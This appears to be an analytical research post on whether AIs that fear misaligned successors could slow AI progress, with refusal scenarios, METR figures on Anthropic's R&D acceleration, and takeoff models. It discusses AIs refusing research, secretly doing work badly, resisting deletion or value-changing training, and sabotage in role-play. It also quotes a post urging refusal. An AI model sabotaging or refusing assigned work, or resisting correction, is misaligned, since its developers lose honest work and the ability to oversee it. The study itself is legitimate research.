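If an AI refuses to do a piece of research, the laboratory can give the task to a person or an older model, and loses only the difference between the AI's contribution and the substitute's. A refusing AI has an advantage over a human researcher who resigns in protest, because every copy of the model is likely to refuse at once. But the laboratory can retrain the model until it complies. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a forum post that urges AIs to refuse, concedes that companies can keep trying until they succeed and can punish refusal. One commenter adds that a model aware of its situation would expect this, and would see that an open refusal mainly shows developers what to train out of the next version.

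An AI could instead accept the work and do it badly. This can slow development more than a refusal, because the developers do not know that they need a substitute. A misleading experiment wastes computing time and then the weeks that researchers spend building on it. Automatic checks limit the damage, since code has to pass its tests and a new training method has to raise a score. Bad work is harder to catch on tasks that call for judgment, such as deciding which experiment to run next or explaining why the last one failed.

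Developers could respond with *low-stakes control*, a set of methods for getting good work out of a possibly untrustworthy model in settings where no single failure would be a disaster. Another commenter on the post worries that an irresponsible company could use these methods to make reluctant AIs do capabilities research, but does not think this is a strong reason to stop developing the methods, because early automated researchers probably won't refuse to do the work.

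Finally, an AI could tell its developers that they should stop. A third commenter doubts that laboratories would listen, because the best arguments might be difficult for humans to follow, the researchers would badly want to continue, and their managers would press them to train the objections out of the model. Even people with authority have trouble persuading a company to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes Anthropic as moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei was asking all companies to slow together, so this is an imperfect test, but a model would start with much less influence than he has.

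### Improvements that escape the brake

When Salib published his argument on the Alignment Forum, several readers objected that much self-improvement doesn't require creating a new mind. People take stimulants and practise their skills without fearing they will become someone else. An AI could likewise get faster processors, learn more about the world, run more copies of itself or train narrow systems to act as extensions of itself.

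Salib replied that the improvements relevant to his argument are those that could plausibly change an AI's goals in ways it had not planned. By that test, the main kinds of improvement fall roughly into this order, with the most threatening first:

| Improvement | Why it might threaten the AI's goals | How much reason the AI has to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A new training run | The new model learns its goals from scratch and may learn different ones | Most |
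| Further training of the same model | Training alters the parameters that hold the goals, though it starts from the present ones | Much, but less if the AI chooses its own lessons and can check the result |
| More copies | Copies compete if each cares only about what it does itself, and their goals may drift apart | Depends on the AI's goals |
| Faster hardware | The parameters stay the same, though a large gain in speed might change behaviour | Little |
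| Better tools | The AI itself stays the same, unless the tool is a capable agent | Almost none |

Salib argues that even copying itself can be risky for an AI. A copy starts out with identical goals, but the two can still conflict if those goals are self-referential. For example, an AI that wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends would gain an equally capable rival for the same metal. One reader suggested that the AI could delete each copy once the copy had finished its task, and forbid copies of copies. That would limit goal drift, but a copy with self-referential goals would have a reason to resist deletion. The precaution therefore works best for AIs without such goals, which are less at risk from their copies.

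On hardware, Salib cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a change in speed alone can greatly alter a system's behaviour and priorities. An AI would also find it hard to build faster hardware for itself without anyone noticing, because people own the chip factories and data centres. But that ownership also lets people buy more chips and run more copies whether or not the AI approves, so its reluctance would slow development less.

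Salib accepts that some improvements carry less risk, but thinks they are less likely to transform what an AI can do. His critics expect these improvements to accumulate. In the discussion of the refusal proposal, one commenter argues that the first AI as good as a top human researcher would find it fairly easy to improve without changing its character unacceptably. It could write itself a new curriculum, as people do when they study, or experiment with the program that produced it. The best training methods at that point would be the ones that had just produced this AI, so small variations on them should produce similar systems.

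The last point is reasonable for small steps but weaker for larger ones, since Salib's bending and casting AIs also came from the same objective and differed because one was more capable. An AI would have to judge how large a step it could take before the result no longer resembled it. The commenter accepts that careful self-improvement would be slower than unrestricted self-improvement. If so, reluctance would still slow an intelligence explosion that it could not stop.

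Companies currently get much of their progress from the upper rows of the table. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits a number of the past year's gains, particularly in programming and mathematics, to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. This method further trains an existing model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The training changes the model's parameters, so an AI that feared its goals would be altered would have reason to object. But the AI does not start the training, and can hold it back only by withholding work on the problems, checks and code.

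### How much development depends on AI at one company

The most detailed evidence on how much companies need that work comes from Anthropic, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw figures on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and the company's own forecasts and analyses of the speed-up, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of much of the report. They also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

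The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company has thus made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its former pace. Based on everything they had seen, most METR staff concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

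Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR considers that share very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, with fully autonomous contributions playing a smaller part so far.

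The estimated acceleration also depends on how one analyses the tests. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone would support the view that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old rate. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on the scores of unreleased models. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, and further training improves performance most readily on those tasks.

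Employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May about a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own research on how poorly calibrated such answers are.

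Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Salvaggio notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. KSL reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

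### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's public figures were lower than METR's, although a company preparing to sell shares might want to exaggerate its speed. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

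METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's later estimates of the speed-up remained below 2. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put it at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the equivalent document for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and its own estimate of 1.9 to the newer unreleased models in its data.

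These disagreements are small compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Whether the acceleration has reached a factor of 2 matters for Anthropic's safety commitments, but a reluctant AI could slow the company substantially even if the factor is only 1.7.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company, which used its own models to make the ratings, put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The index suggests how hard Claude would be to replace. A researcher who loses an AI assistant can carry on alone, only more slowly, but if an AI stops leading a project, someone has to take over work that no person has been directing in detail. The index does not measure speed, because leading 26% of the work could produce much more or much less than 26% of the progress.

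Claude wrote 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May. The company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

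People still supply most of the judgment in AI development. Salvaggio describes an experiment from July 2026 in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of unpublished machine learning papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to abandon an approach. A reluctant AI today would therefore mainly withhold engineering labour, which people can supply themselves, though more slowly.

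### What would be lost if the help stopped

METR's two estimates allow a rough calculation. Let a be the present pace of progress as a multiple of the pace before October 2025, and let s be the share of the increase that comes from AI. If AI stopped helping, the pace would fall from a to

1 + (1 − s) × (a − 1),

and the company would lose s × (a − 1)/a of its present speed. The table uses METR's central estimate and the two ends of its range, with s at 80% throughout.

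| Present pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without the AI help | Speed lost | Time needed for what now takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% | 15 months |
| 2 | 1.2 | 40% | 20 months |
| 3 | 1.4 | 53% | 26 months |

On the central estimate, Anthropic would lose about 40% of its speed if every model refused to help at all. It would lose about 20% if the AIs' work were half as valuable as usual, or if an older, more willing model could supply half of the missing help.

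The calculation leaves out the help AI already gave before October 2025, which is part of the old pace. If a tenth of that pace came from AI, a complete refusal would slow development by 45% instead of 40%. The immediate disruption could be worse because staff would have to maintain a large amount of code they did not write, but over time they would adapt and the company could hire more engineers. The figures also describe one company and rely on an 80% share that METR itself considers uncertain, so they indicate only the rough size of the effect.

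Even so, they show that a refusal today would set Anthropic back but would not halt AI development. It would remove most of the recent acceleration, but the company would still be moving slightly faster than it did in 2024 and 2025, when its models were already improving quickly.

AIs would have more power to slow development if they did more of it. If progress ran at ten times the old pace and AI accounted for the whole increase, a refusal would cut the speed by 90%. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon." METR also found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The skills that would let an AI take over more of the research are among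 those it needs before it can pause at all, so its power to slow development would probably grow as a pause became possible.

### Whether present models object

Anthropic could hardly use Claude to write most of its code if Claude regularly refused, so the evidence from Anthropic counts against a strong, general reluctance in present models. It does not rule out a weaker one, because nobody knows how fast the company would move if its models always did their best. Most of the work also comes in small pieces that a model may not connect with building a successor.

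N8 Programs collected two cases that come closer to Salib's argument. GLM-5.3 worried about misgeneralisation, and Fable 5.2 reportedly tried to protect its values during training. Both cases concern how training would change models, and neither model is known to have declined to build a successor.

People have acted out such a refusal in role-playing exercises about the future of AI. A commenter on the refusal proposal recalls one in which all the AIs were misaligned and would not start an intelligence explosion because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another, the American AI distrusted the people in power and stopped working on capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, but was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. These exercises show that players find the behaviour plausible, but they are not evidence about real models.

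*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* is likewise about what AIs ought to do. It argues that near-future AIs gain little by speeding up progress, because the models they help to build will replace them and companies will try to give each generation goals that suit the company. If humans lose control, AIs may not gain it either, and unchecked competition could be almost as bad for AIs as for people. The post concludes that AIs should refuse any research that does not mainly serve safety. According to the post, this argument will probably not be enough for current systems, which lack the necessary independence.

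Another commenter doubts that later systems would be persuaded either, because companies reward AIs for productive research, which favours AIs with convenient beliefs, such as that existing alignment methods will probably work on their successors. Someone else replies that more capable AIs will think more clearly about the danger, so their uncertainty should shrink even though human uncertainty has not.

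No published experiment isolates the fear of a misaligned successor from the other reasons a model might have for declining such research. Its developers may have trained it to be careful with dangerous technology, it may think the project would harm people, or it may object to being replaced by any successor. To separate these motives, researchers could give a model the same task several times, changing only the stated goals of the system it would be building. The most informative version would describe a successor that suits people well but does not share the model's goals. If the model helped build other successors but refused to help build this one, it would be behaving as Salib predicts. Researchers would still have to check that it was not repeating an argument from its training data, which may include posts urging AIs to refuse.

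## How the pause would change the speed of an intelligence explosion

Such an experiment could show whether AIs hold back, but not how much their restraint would slow progress. The size of the slowdown depends on how strongly AI progress accelerates further AI progress. Economists and forecasters have modelled this feedback without including reluctance, but it is simple to add. AIs might withhold part of their effort all the time, stop before each new generation, or stop once for a long period. Each affects takeoff speed differently, and a single long stop could make the takeoff faster once it began.

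### When progress speeds up

Researchers usually measure the level of AI software, A, by the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If that requirement halves, A has doubled. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A grew about 2.5-fold a year.

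A simple version of the standard economic model makes the growth rate of A depend on research effort, R, and on A itself:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

The constant c sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures the returns to more effort. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, and raises it by less if λ is below 1, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. It is above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

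As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AIs do all of it, better software also means more or better researchers on the same chips. If research effort is proportional to A, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β).

Progress then speeds up if λ/β is above 1. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.7, and software improves tenfold. The AIs now supply ten times as much research, but ideas are five times as hard to find, so the growth rate doubles and the next tenfold improvement takes half as long. If β were 1, the two effects would cancel and every tenfold improvement would take the same time. If β were 1.3, each would take twice as long as the one before, and progress would keep slowing unless the AIs got more chips or more human help.

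Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* treats AI improving AI as a positive feedback loop, and such loops produce accelerating growth only under certain conditions.

### What the published models contain

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, study what happens when AIs improve their own software without additional computing power. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, the counterpart of λ/β. They estimate these returns mainly from trends in how efficiently AIs reach a given level of performance, then adjust them upwards because better software also makes models more capable with the same computing power.

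Their other important input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They interviewed people about how far efficiency could exceed the human brain's, and asked others to review the answers. One of the two later accepted in a forum discussion that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations, so very dramatic explosions should be given a higher probability. A pause would change how long AIs took to reach this limit, but not the limit itself.

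AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has also modelled what happens when computing power keeps growing. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with the automation of coding. AIs then acquire *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, once an AI's taste matches the best human researcher's, human researchers are obsolete and AIs improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

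In this model, whether the takeoff is very fast depends on research taste. With the median settings, improvements in taste alone would not make it very fast, because each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Takeoff is faster in the full model, where computing power also grows and better coding helps a little. The full model's results range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more computing power is available.

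Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own settings and got a 26% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance that it would do so within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% after considering factors the model omits, such as the automation of chip design and manufacturing. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo calls the model the best of its kind but trusts it less on takeoff speed than on when AI will reach a given ability.

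Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could already keep accelerating even if computing power and human labour stopped growing, provided that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

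Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They base this on reports from Anthropic employees that AI made them four times as productive, over a period in which Claude models gained 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

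In the equation above, their calculation gives a λ/β of about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. But at 9% per point, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by only about 0.6%, less than the 1% the equation assumes. The equation therefore describes a time when AIs do nearly all the research, and overstates how much progress speeds up further progress today.

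None of the three models has a term for AI reluctance to help. AI Futures Project varies how good AIs are at coding and research taste, but assumes that they use these skills. Davidson and Houlden's main inputs concern what research can achieve, not whether AIs are willing to do it. Cunningham and colleagues discuss political and social barriers, such as local opposition to data centres. They would also like to model the decision to automate research, meaning the laboratories' decision rather than the AIs'.

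The published forecasts thus assume that AIs cooperate. Lifland gives a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automation of coding. If reluctance stopped all progress for that year, this chance would fall to zero, and the chance of superintelligence within three years would fall to the chance of reaching it within two years without a pause.

### Which inputs have been measured

Most of the inputs to these models are uncertain, and there are no estimates for the pause. All the estimates in the table except the last row come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

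| Input | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | 3-fold a year for initial training, 3.5- to 10-fold for the whole process | Uncertain figures for the computing power behind models since 2024 |
| Growth of the world's AI computing power | 3.3-fold a year | Does not show how much goes to research |
| Returns to research (λ/β) | About 1 | Leaves out rapid recent growth in AI research labour |
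| Gain in research productivity per index point | 9% | Relies on employees' own reports |
| How well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power | Inconclusive | Too little data from companies |
| Share of effort AIs would withhold, length of their pauses, and whether pauses would shrink | None | No published experiment isolates the motive |

The estimate of λ/β may already be too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that runs AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If those coders made up a substantial part of research effort, effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, and the same progress implies lower returns. Cunningham and colleagues assume this share of computing power is still small, but companies do not publish it.

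The numerical examples that follow are illustrations. Their starting points are round numbers, although some of the growth rates come from the table.

### If AIs always withhold part of their effort

Suppose that AIs withhold a share s of the research they could do. Research effort is then (1 − s) × A instead of A. This multiplies the growth rate by (1 − s)^λ, so every stage of the takeoff takes longer by a factor of

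(1 − s)^(−λ).

| Share of effort withheld | Time needed if λ = 1 | Time needed if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as long | 1.1 times as long |
| 50% | 2 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| 90% | 10 times as long | 3.2 times as long |

If AIs withhold half the research effort and λ is 1, each improvement takes twice as long. If the first three tenfold improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, they now take 24, 12 and 6. Withholding a fixed share of effort doesn't change the exponent λ − β, so each improvement still takes half as long as the one before, and the intelligence explosion still happens, but more slowly.

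This slowdown could also end suddenly. If AIs withholding 90% of their effort learned to align their successors, they could start working at full effort, and the pace would jump tenfold. People might have taken the earlier slow progress as evidence that no explosion was under way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that, in AI research generally, improvements can already be compounding from one development cycle to the next before anyone sees the acceleration.

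The loss might be smaller than the table shows, because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If researchers are already waiting for chips to become available, λ for labour alone is low, and fewer researchers may produce almost as much.

The length of the delay also depends on which work the AIs withhold. In the AI Futures Project's model, better coding helps less and less as the supply of chips for experiments becomes the bottleneck, whereas better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. At that point, an AI that coded slowly might cause little delay, but one that deliberately chose poor experiments would waste chips, its developers' scarcest resource.

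The formula also assumes that AIs do all the research, so it gives an infinite delay if they refuse completely, but people would continue without them. A complete refusal would halve the research effort when AIs and people can do equal amounts, and remove 99% of it when AIs can do 99 times as much as people. The same degree of reluctance therefore matters more as the takeoff proceeds, if people cannot replace the AIs with willing systems.

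Reluctance could stop the acceleration if it increased as AIs became more capable. Take λ = 1 and β = 0.7 again. Suppose that AIs work at full effort at first, at half effort after a tenfold improvement in software, and at a quarter after a hundredfold improvement. Their actual research effort then goes from 1 to 5 to 25. Ideas also get about five times harder to find with each tenfold improvement, so the growth rate stays constant.

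AIs might become more reluctant to build successors if greater capability made them more aware of the danger. But the same capability would also help them remove the danger.

### If AIs pause before each generation

An AI might instead wait until it had learned to align the next system, and then work at full effort. Each generation would begin with a pause, which would lengthen the development cycle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats the length of that cycle as a separate quantity from the strength of the feedback.

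Suppose each generation brings a tenfold improvement in software, the first takes 12 months of work, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without pauses, the total time (12 + 6 + 3 + …) never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. If the AIs also pause for 6 months before the first generation, 3 before the second, 1.5 before the third and so on, the pauses add at most 12 months, and the total stays within 36. But if every pause lasts 6 months, the total time grows without limit as the number of generations increases.

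| Generations completed | Months without pauses | Months with halving pauses | Months with six-month pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 27 | 30 |
| 3 | 21 | 31.5 | 39 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 34.9 | 53.3 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 84.0 |

The first generation arrives after 18 months whether or not the later pauses shrink. If they do shrink, the fifth generation arrives about a year and a half sooner than it otherwise would, and the tenth arrives four years sooner. Anyone judging the effect of reluctance from the first pause would therefore learn very little about the later ones.

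A constant pause prevents runaway acceleration, but progress remains extremely fast. By the later generations, the pause takes up almost all the time, so a tenfold improvement arrives every six months. That is twice as fast as the highest estimate for recent software progress and about four times as fast as the threefold annual gain. Each pause would have to last about 25 months to hold progress to threefold a year.

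The pauses will shrink only if AIs get faster at aligning their successors as they improve. More capable AIs should do alignment research faster, but their successors will also be more capable and may be harder to align. Suppose that each generation works on alignment three times as fast as the last. If each successor is 1.5 times as hard to align as the one before, each pause will be half as long as the last. If it is three times as hard, the pauses will stay the same length, and if it is six times as hard, they will double. With pauses of 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 months, five generations would take more than 17 years.

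AI agents beat experienced researchers at correcting ten known alignment failures, which suggests that AIs can speed up alignment research when tests already exist. Salib expects less capable AIs to stay stuck for longer, which is another reason to think pauses would get shorter as AIs become more capable. However, nobody has measured how much harder each successor would be to align, and more capable systems may fail in ways that existing tests do not cover.

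Even if the pauses shrink toward zero, their total length may have no limit. For example, if the *n*th pause lasts 6/*n* months, the pauses last 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum grows without limit. In practice this hardly matters, because ten generations would still take less than 42 months, and how soon AI reaches a particular capability is more important than whether the series ends.

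No real series of models would follow these numbers for long. The tenth generation would need less than a day of work, but training and testing a new model take time even if AIs have already done the research. If every generation needed at least three months, progress would eventually settle at one generation every three months, even without reluctance. Constant six-month pauses would lengthen that interval to nine months. If the pauses halved with each generation, they would gradually disappear, and the interval would return to three months.

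The examples also assume that all other work stops during a pause. If people continued research that did not depend on the reluctant AI while it worked on alignment, a six-month pause would add nothing to a generation that needed 12 months of that research, but would add three months to one that needed only three. Overlap would therefore cancel most of the early delay but leave much of the later delay, when research takes little time and alignment is the bottleneck.

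### If AIs pause once for a long time

An AI might also have only one difficult problem to solve. Once it understood how trained systems store their goals, it could perhaps align every later successor by the same method. Its reluctance would then cause one long pause at the start and none afterwards.

The pause would delay the takeoff, and it would probably also make the takeoff faster, because companies would keep buying chips in the meantime. The world's AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, there would be about 11 times as much after two years, and an AI that then resumed its research could run many more copies of itself and many more experiments at once. If computing power and everything else stayed the same during the pause, the takeoff would start later but proceed at its original speed.

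To include this in the equation, let K be the available computing power and κ (kappa) the strength of its effect on research:

growth rate of A = c × K^κ × A^(λ−β).

Extra chips do not speed up software research if κ is 0, and doubling the chips doubles its speed if κ is 1. Suppose the takeoff would last 24 months with the initial supply of chips, as in the example without pauses, and the supply grows 3.3-fold a year during and after the pause.

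| Effect of computing power (κ) | Takeoff without a pause | Takeoff after a two-year pause | How much later it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 16 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 2 months | 14 months |

If computing power matters, a two-year pause makes the takeoff that follows much shorter. With κ at 1, the takeoff lasts two months instead of 12, so the pause postpones its end by only about 14 months. The shorter takeoff matters more than the delay, because after a long wait people would face much faster change. The last row is probably too extreme, because it requires research to speed up fully in proportion to the number of chips. The right value of κ is unknown, because the attempt to measure how well researchers and experimental computing power substitute for each other was inconclusive.

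Kokotajlo suggests that delays in general could make the takeoff faster, because computing power accumulates in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's model instead links earlier arrival of advanced AI with a faster takeoff, partly because the settings that make automation more effective speed up progress both before and after AIs take over the research. Kokotajlo is unsure that this link is correct, and part of him thinks that a later takeoff should be extremely fast because of the "vast amounts of compute that will have piled up by then".

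He was not discussing reluctant AIs, but his reason applies to them too, and may apply more clearly. When advanced AI arrives late because research is difficult, the same difficulty may also slow the takeoff, counteracting the effect of the accumulated chips. When a pause ends because AIs have solved successor alignment, no such difficulty remains, because the AIs could already improve AI and were waiting only for that solution.

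Accumulated chips could also make better use of the software that AIs invent. There is evidence that past advances in AI methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. One study estimates that they made initial training 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case in which

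capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computing power available for training and min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Better software helps only if there is enough computing power to exploit it.

Suppose that software (A) and computing power (T) both start at 10, which gives a capability of 100. If AIs improve A to 100 while T stays at 10, capability remains at 100 because the new methods need larger training runs. But if T first rises to 100 during a pause, the same improvement in software raises capability to 10,000, because the AIs no longer face a shortage of computing power.

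Past methods may have favoured large training runs only because computing power was growing and researchers looked for methods that exploited it. In that case, AIs with a fixed number of chips might find methods that suited that number. They would lose less by starting early, and a pause would do less to speed up the later takeoff.

### Whether a reluctant AI would let computing power accumulate

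An AI that wanted to prevent a dangerous successor might also try to stop chips from accumulating. In the last example, people could use the accumulated chips without any new software. Training a larger model with the old methods would raise capability from 100 to 1,000 and produce the kind of successor the AI was trying to prevent.

More hardware does not always threaten the AI. Salib considers faster hardware a relatively low-risk improvement, but warns that even this could give the AI new goals. During the pause, the AI could use extra chips to run more copies of itself and test more ideas about alignment. If it expected to solve alignment and keep its influence over research, it would also want the chips ready for an aligned successor. It would have more reason to oppose the extra chips if it expected people to train the next model without it.

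Even a determined AI could do little to stop computing power from growing, because people own the chip factories and data centres. It could refuse to help design chips, but Lifland points out that hardware takes longer to develop and produce than software. Refusing today would have little effect on the chips delivered in the next few months, so computing power would probably still grow during a short pause.

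Investors might slow the accumulation of chips more than the AI could. AI companies fund much of their research with money from investors who expect better models and higher revenue. A long halt in progress could make that money scarce, whatever the AI's attitude to chips. But businesses could keep finding uses for existing models, and the resulting revenue could pay for more hardware. The net effect depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from expectations of more capable AI.

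The 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power in the example may not last, for reasons unrelated to AI reluctance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. Cunningham and colleagues also mention shortages of power and capital as possible limits.

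Slower growth in computing power would weaken the effect but not remove it. If computing power grew only 1.8-fold a year, it would increase about 3.2-fold over a two-year pause, instead of 11-fold. With κ at 1 and growth staying at that lower rate, the takeoff would last about six months instead of two. The pause would delay the takeoff by two years without changing its speed only if the supply of chips stopped growing for the whole pause.

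## Whether rival developers and rival AIs would cancel the delay

The delays calculated so far assume that every AI able to build a more capable successor holds back. But several companies develop advanced AI, and one AI's reluctance does not stop the others from building successors.

### How the leader's lead limits the delay

Suppose the leading company's AI pauses for 24 months, and the next company is four months behind and has an AI that does not pause. After four months the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped, and it keeps going. If it advances as fast as the leader would have, the frontier (the most capable AI anywhere) stays four months behind where it would have been. The delay to the frontier is therefore the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter.

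The leading company would probably not stop completely, because its human researchers would carry on. On METR's central estimate, if Anthropic's AIs refused completely, the company would slow by about 40%. A leader slowed by that much loses 0.4 months of its lead every month, so a follower four months behind and moving at full speed would catch up after ten months. The frontier would then be four months behind where it would have been without the refusal, and the delay would stop growing. If the refusal ended after six months, the delay would be 2.4 months.

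This limit assumes that the follower can overtake the leader as easily as it can catch up. That may be false for a company that relies on *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* describes a widespread belief that Chinese companies made much of their recent progress this way, though several of them deny it. If the leader paused, such a company would have no stronger model to copy once it caught up, so the delay could be longer than the original lead.

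### How far apart the leading companies are

The research organisation Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after the model's release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company can overtake its own model, so these figures are only a rough guide to how far one company is ahead of the next.

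The leading companies were very close in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) placed Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in March on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch index, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI level again in late November, at about 174. Judging by these scores, a pause by only one of the two companies' AIs would hardly delay the frontier.

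Other companies are further behind. In Epoch AI's scores up to June 2026, Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, also released in April, scored lower than GPT-5 had eight months before. Gaps of this size would matter only if the AIs of every company ahead were reluctant, because the length of the delay depends on how far behind the most advanced company whose AI does not pause is.

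Public scores may not show who is ahead. Parekh describes an unreleased OpenAI model that predicts text better than anything the company has released, by a measure OpenAI has used since GPT-3.5. Each company calculates this measure on its own data, so outsiders can't use it to compare OpenAI's unreleased models with Anthropic's. The leader also depends on the field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but puts Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 in software engineering. The software engineering scores may be more relevant for a company that uses AI mainly to write research code.

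### How far behind open-weight models are

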